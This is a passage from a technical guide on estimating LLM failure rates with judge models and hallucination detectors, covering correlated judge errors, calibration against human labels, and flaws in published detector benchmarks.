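So far we have assumed that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Suppose the second check still wrongly flags 10% of all good replies, but flags half of the good replies that the first check wrongly flagged. This could happen if, for example, both checks tend to flag replies with rare names. Then about 47 good replies stay flagged instead of 9, and only 48% of the final flags are correct.

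Assuming that the checks are independent also makes the corrected rate wrong. Independent checks would together catch 72% of bad replies (0.8 × 0.9) and wrongly flag 1% of good ones (0.1 × 0.1). With those figures, the 90 replies that stay flagged give a corrected rate of (0.090 − 0.01) ÷ (0.72 − 0.01), or about 11%, nearly double the true rate. It is safest to treat the two checks as one and measure their combined error rates on labelled replies. Here the combined false-alarm rate is 5%, which gives the correct rate of 6%.

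Judge models often seem to make the same mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had models choose the better of two replies, sometimes by majority vote over several verdicts from the same model. The correlation between errors in repeated verdicts was 0.66 to 0.97, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Going from one vote to five raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Groups of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

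A second check that works differently from the first is therefore better than asking another model the same question. A model judging from memory may credit Trollope's novel to Charlotte Brontë just as the first model did, but a library catalogue would list the correct author.

### Calibrating a judge model

A judge model's error rates depend heavily on its instructions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* compares seven judge models with human labels on 900 answers. People found hallucinations in 45% of the 300 answers by Llama 3 8B. With instructions to look for anything the reference answer didn't support, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 110 of these answers and missed one that contained a hallucination, for a reported rate of 81%. With instructions to count only contradictions and false details, it wrongly flagged 20 and missed 13, for a reported rate of 47%.

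This change helped most judges, but not all. When Llama 3 8B judged answers by Mistral 7B, the new instructions raised the number of bad answers it missed from 43 to 117, out of 153. A judge therefore needs testing with the exact instructions it will use:

1. Write down what counts as a bad reply and put the same definition in the judge's instructions.
2. Draw a random sample of replies and have people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts, which could influence them.
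3. Have a second person label part of the sample, to find out how often people disagree.
4. Calculate the catch rate and false-alarm rate separately, using replies that you didn't use to adjust the instructions.
5. Repeat the test if the judge, its instructions or the kind of prompt changes.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) sets a minimum of 15 human labels for the software the paper introduces. That is far too few to measure a catch rate when failures are rare. At a 6% failure rate, 15 random replies have a 40% chance of including no bad ones. Arawjo also warns that high agreement between a judge and people doesn't justify running statistical tests on the judge's raw scores, because the remaining errors can create a difference that isn't real.

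#### Judges that agree too easily

High overall accuracy can also hide a judge's failure to catch errors. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge feedback on students' programs. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly those rates would be right about 91% of the time, while one that accepted everything would be right about 92.5% of the time.

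On the 1,000 replies in the example, the same judge would catch 15 of the 60 bad replies and wrongly flag 38 good ones. Those 53 flags would give a failure rate of 5.3%, which is close to the true 6% only because the 45 missed replies and the 38 false flags nearly cancel out. They might not do so on the next set of prompts.

Jain and colleagues found that rejecting feedback when at least 4 of the 14 judges objected caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote. Using human labels to estimate each judge's error rates reduced the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback to 1.2 percentage points, from 2.8 with the four-judge rule.

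These judges date from 2025 or earlier and did only one kind of task. GPT-5.4 was too harsh with the stricter instructions, so it isn't safe to assume that a judge will be too lenient.

### Why published detector scores can mislead

To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, and labeling mistakes can make the detector look better or worse than it is. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) examines labels based on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. A common rule counts an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE score against a reference answer is below 0.3. A correct answer can easily fail this test if it is written as a long sentence.

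People labeled 200 answers, a sample that deliberately included many on which ROUGE and a judge model, GPT-4o mini, disagreed. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE classified as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 74% for the judge. Both caught 96% of the wrong answers.

They then scored existing detectors against the judge's labels instead of ROUGE's. Perplexity, which measures how improbable an answer is under the model's own probabilities, dropped the most. On one set of questions, its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That is a 31% drop from the original score, but the paper reports 45.9% because it divides by the lower score. For the same answers, semantic entropy fell from 0.836 to 0.729. Some scores rose, so ROUGE didn't overstate every detector's performance. The new labels also contain the judge's mistakes.

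Part of the problem is that ROUGE gave low scores to long answers whether or not they were true, so a detector could do well just by responding to length. Even with the judge's labels, the average length of several answers from Llama 3.1 8B predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. Anyone testing a detector should include answer length as a baseline.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found a different flaw when it tested 22 detectors on six sets of questions, four of which supplied ready-made right and wrong answers. On HaluEval, a program that only compared the wording of the answers reached an AUROC of 0.98. The paper's own detector scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. HalluSAE's score of 0.93 on HaluEval may therefore be inflated as well.

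Two sets contained answers that models had written freely. On HaluBench, the researchers' detector and an older probe both scored 0.91, while SelfCheckGPT scored 0.54. On RAGTruth, which tests faithfulness to supplied documents, nearly every detector did about as well as guessing. The paper states that none exceeded 0.57, but its results include one at 0.78, so the general pattern is more reliable than the stated limit.

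Label errors can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that randomly changing some of the correct test labels lowered the detectors' scores. Every detector in the study also did worse on texts longer than 5,000 characters, so a test on short passages may overstate how well a detector will work on a long document with replaced entities.

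### Choosing checks for a purpose

For synthetic data, it may be enough to discard everything the first check flags. In the example, this leaves 858 replies, of which 1.4% are bad. Adding the second check keeps 90 more replies but raises the share of bad ones to 1.8%, so it isn't worthwhile if new examples are easy to generate. However, some detectors tend to flag rare but correct names, and discarding these could leave too many familiar names in the data. Comparing the kinds of entity before and after filtering would reveal this.

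A privacy filter needs checks that can run on every message, such as a simple search for real names it missed and fake ones it failed to change back. Any check that uses the original prompt should run on the user's own machine, because sending that prompt to an outside judge would reveal the details the filter is supposed to hide. The rate correction is useful for tracking failures from month to month, as long as someone regularly labels a new sample to confirm that the checks' error rates haven't changed.

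A random sample of replies with human labels is worth collecting, alongside reruns and paraphrases as controls, to make the comparison fair. The labels should be used to estimate the judge's error rates separately for the original and replaced prompts. Suppose 6% of replies are bad in both groups and the judge catches 80% of them. It also wrongly flags 10% of good replies to the original prompts and 14% of good replies to the replaced prompts, because the new names look suspicious. Correcting both groups with the original group's error rates would then give a failure rate of 6% for the original prompts but 11% for the replaced ones, even though the true rates are equal.

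Fiedler found an even larger error when comparing two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. Assuming that each judge had the same error rates on both models made Gemma appear 22 or 33 points less accurate than Qwen, depending on the judge, and both confidence intervals excluded the true difference.
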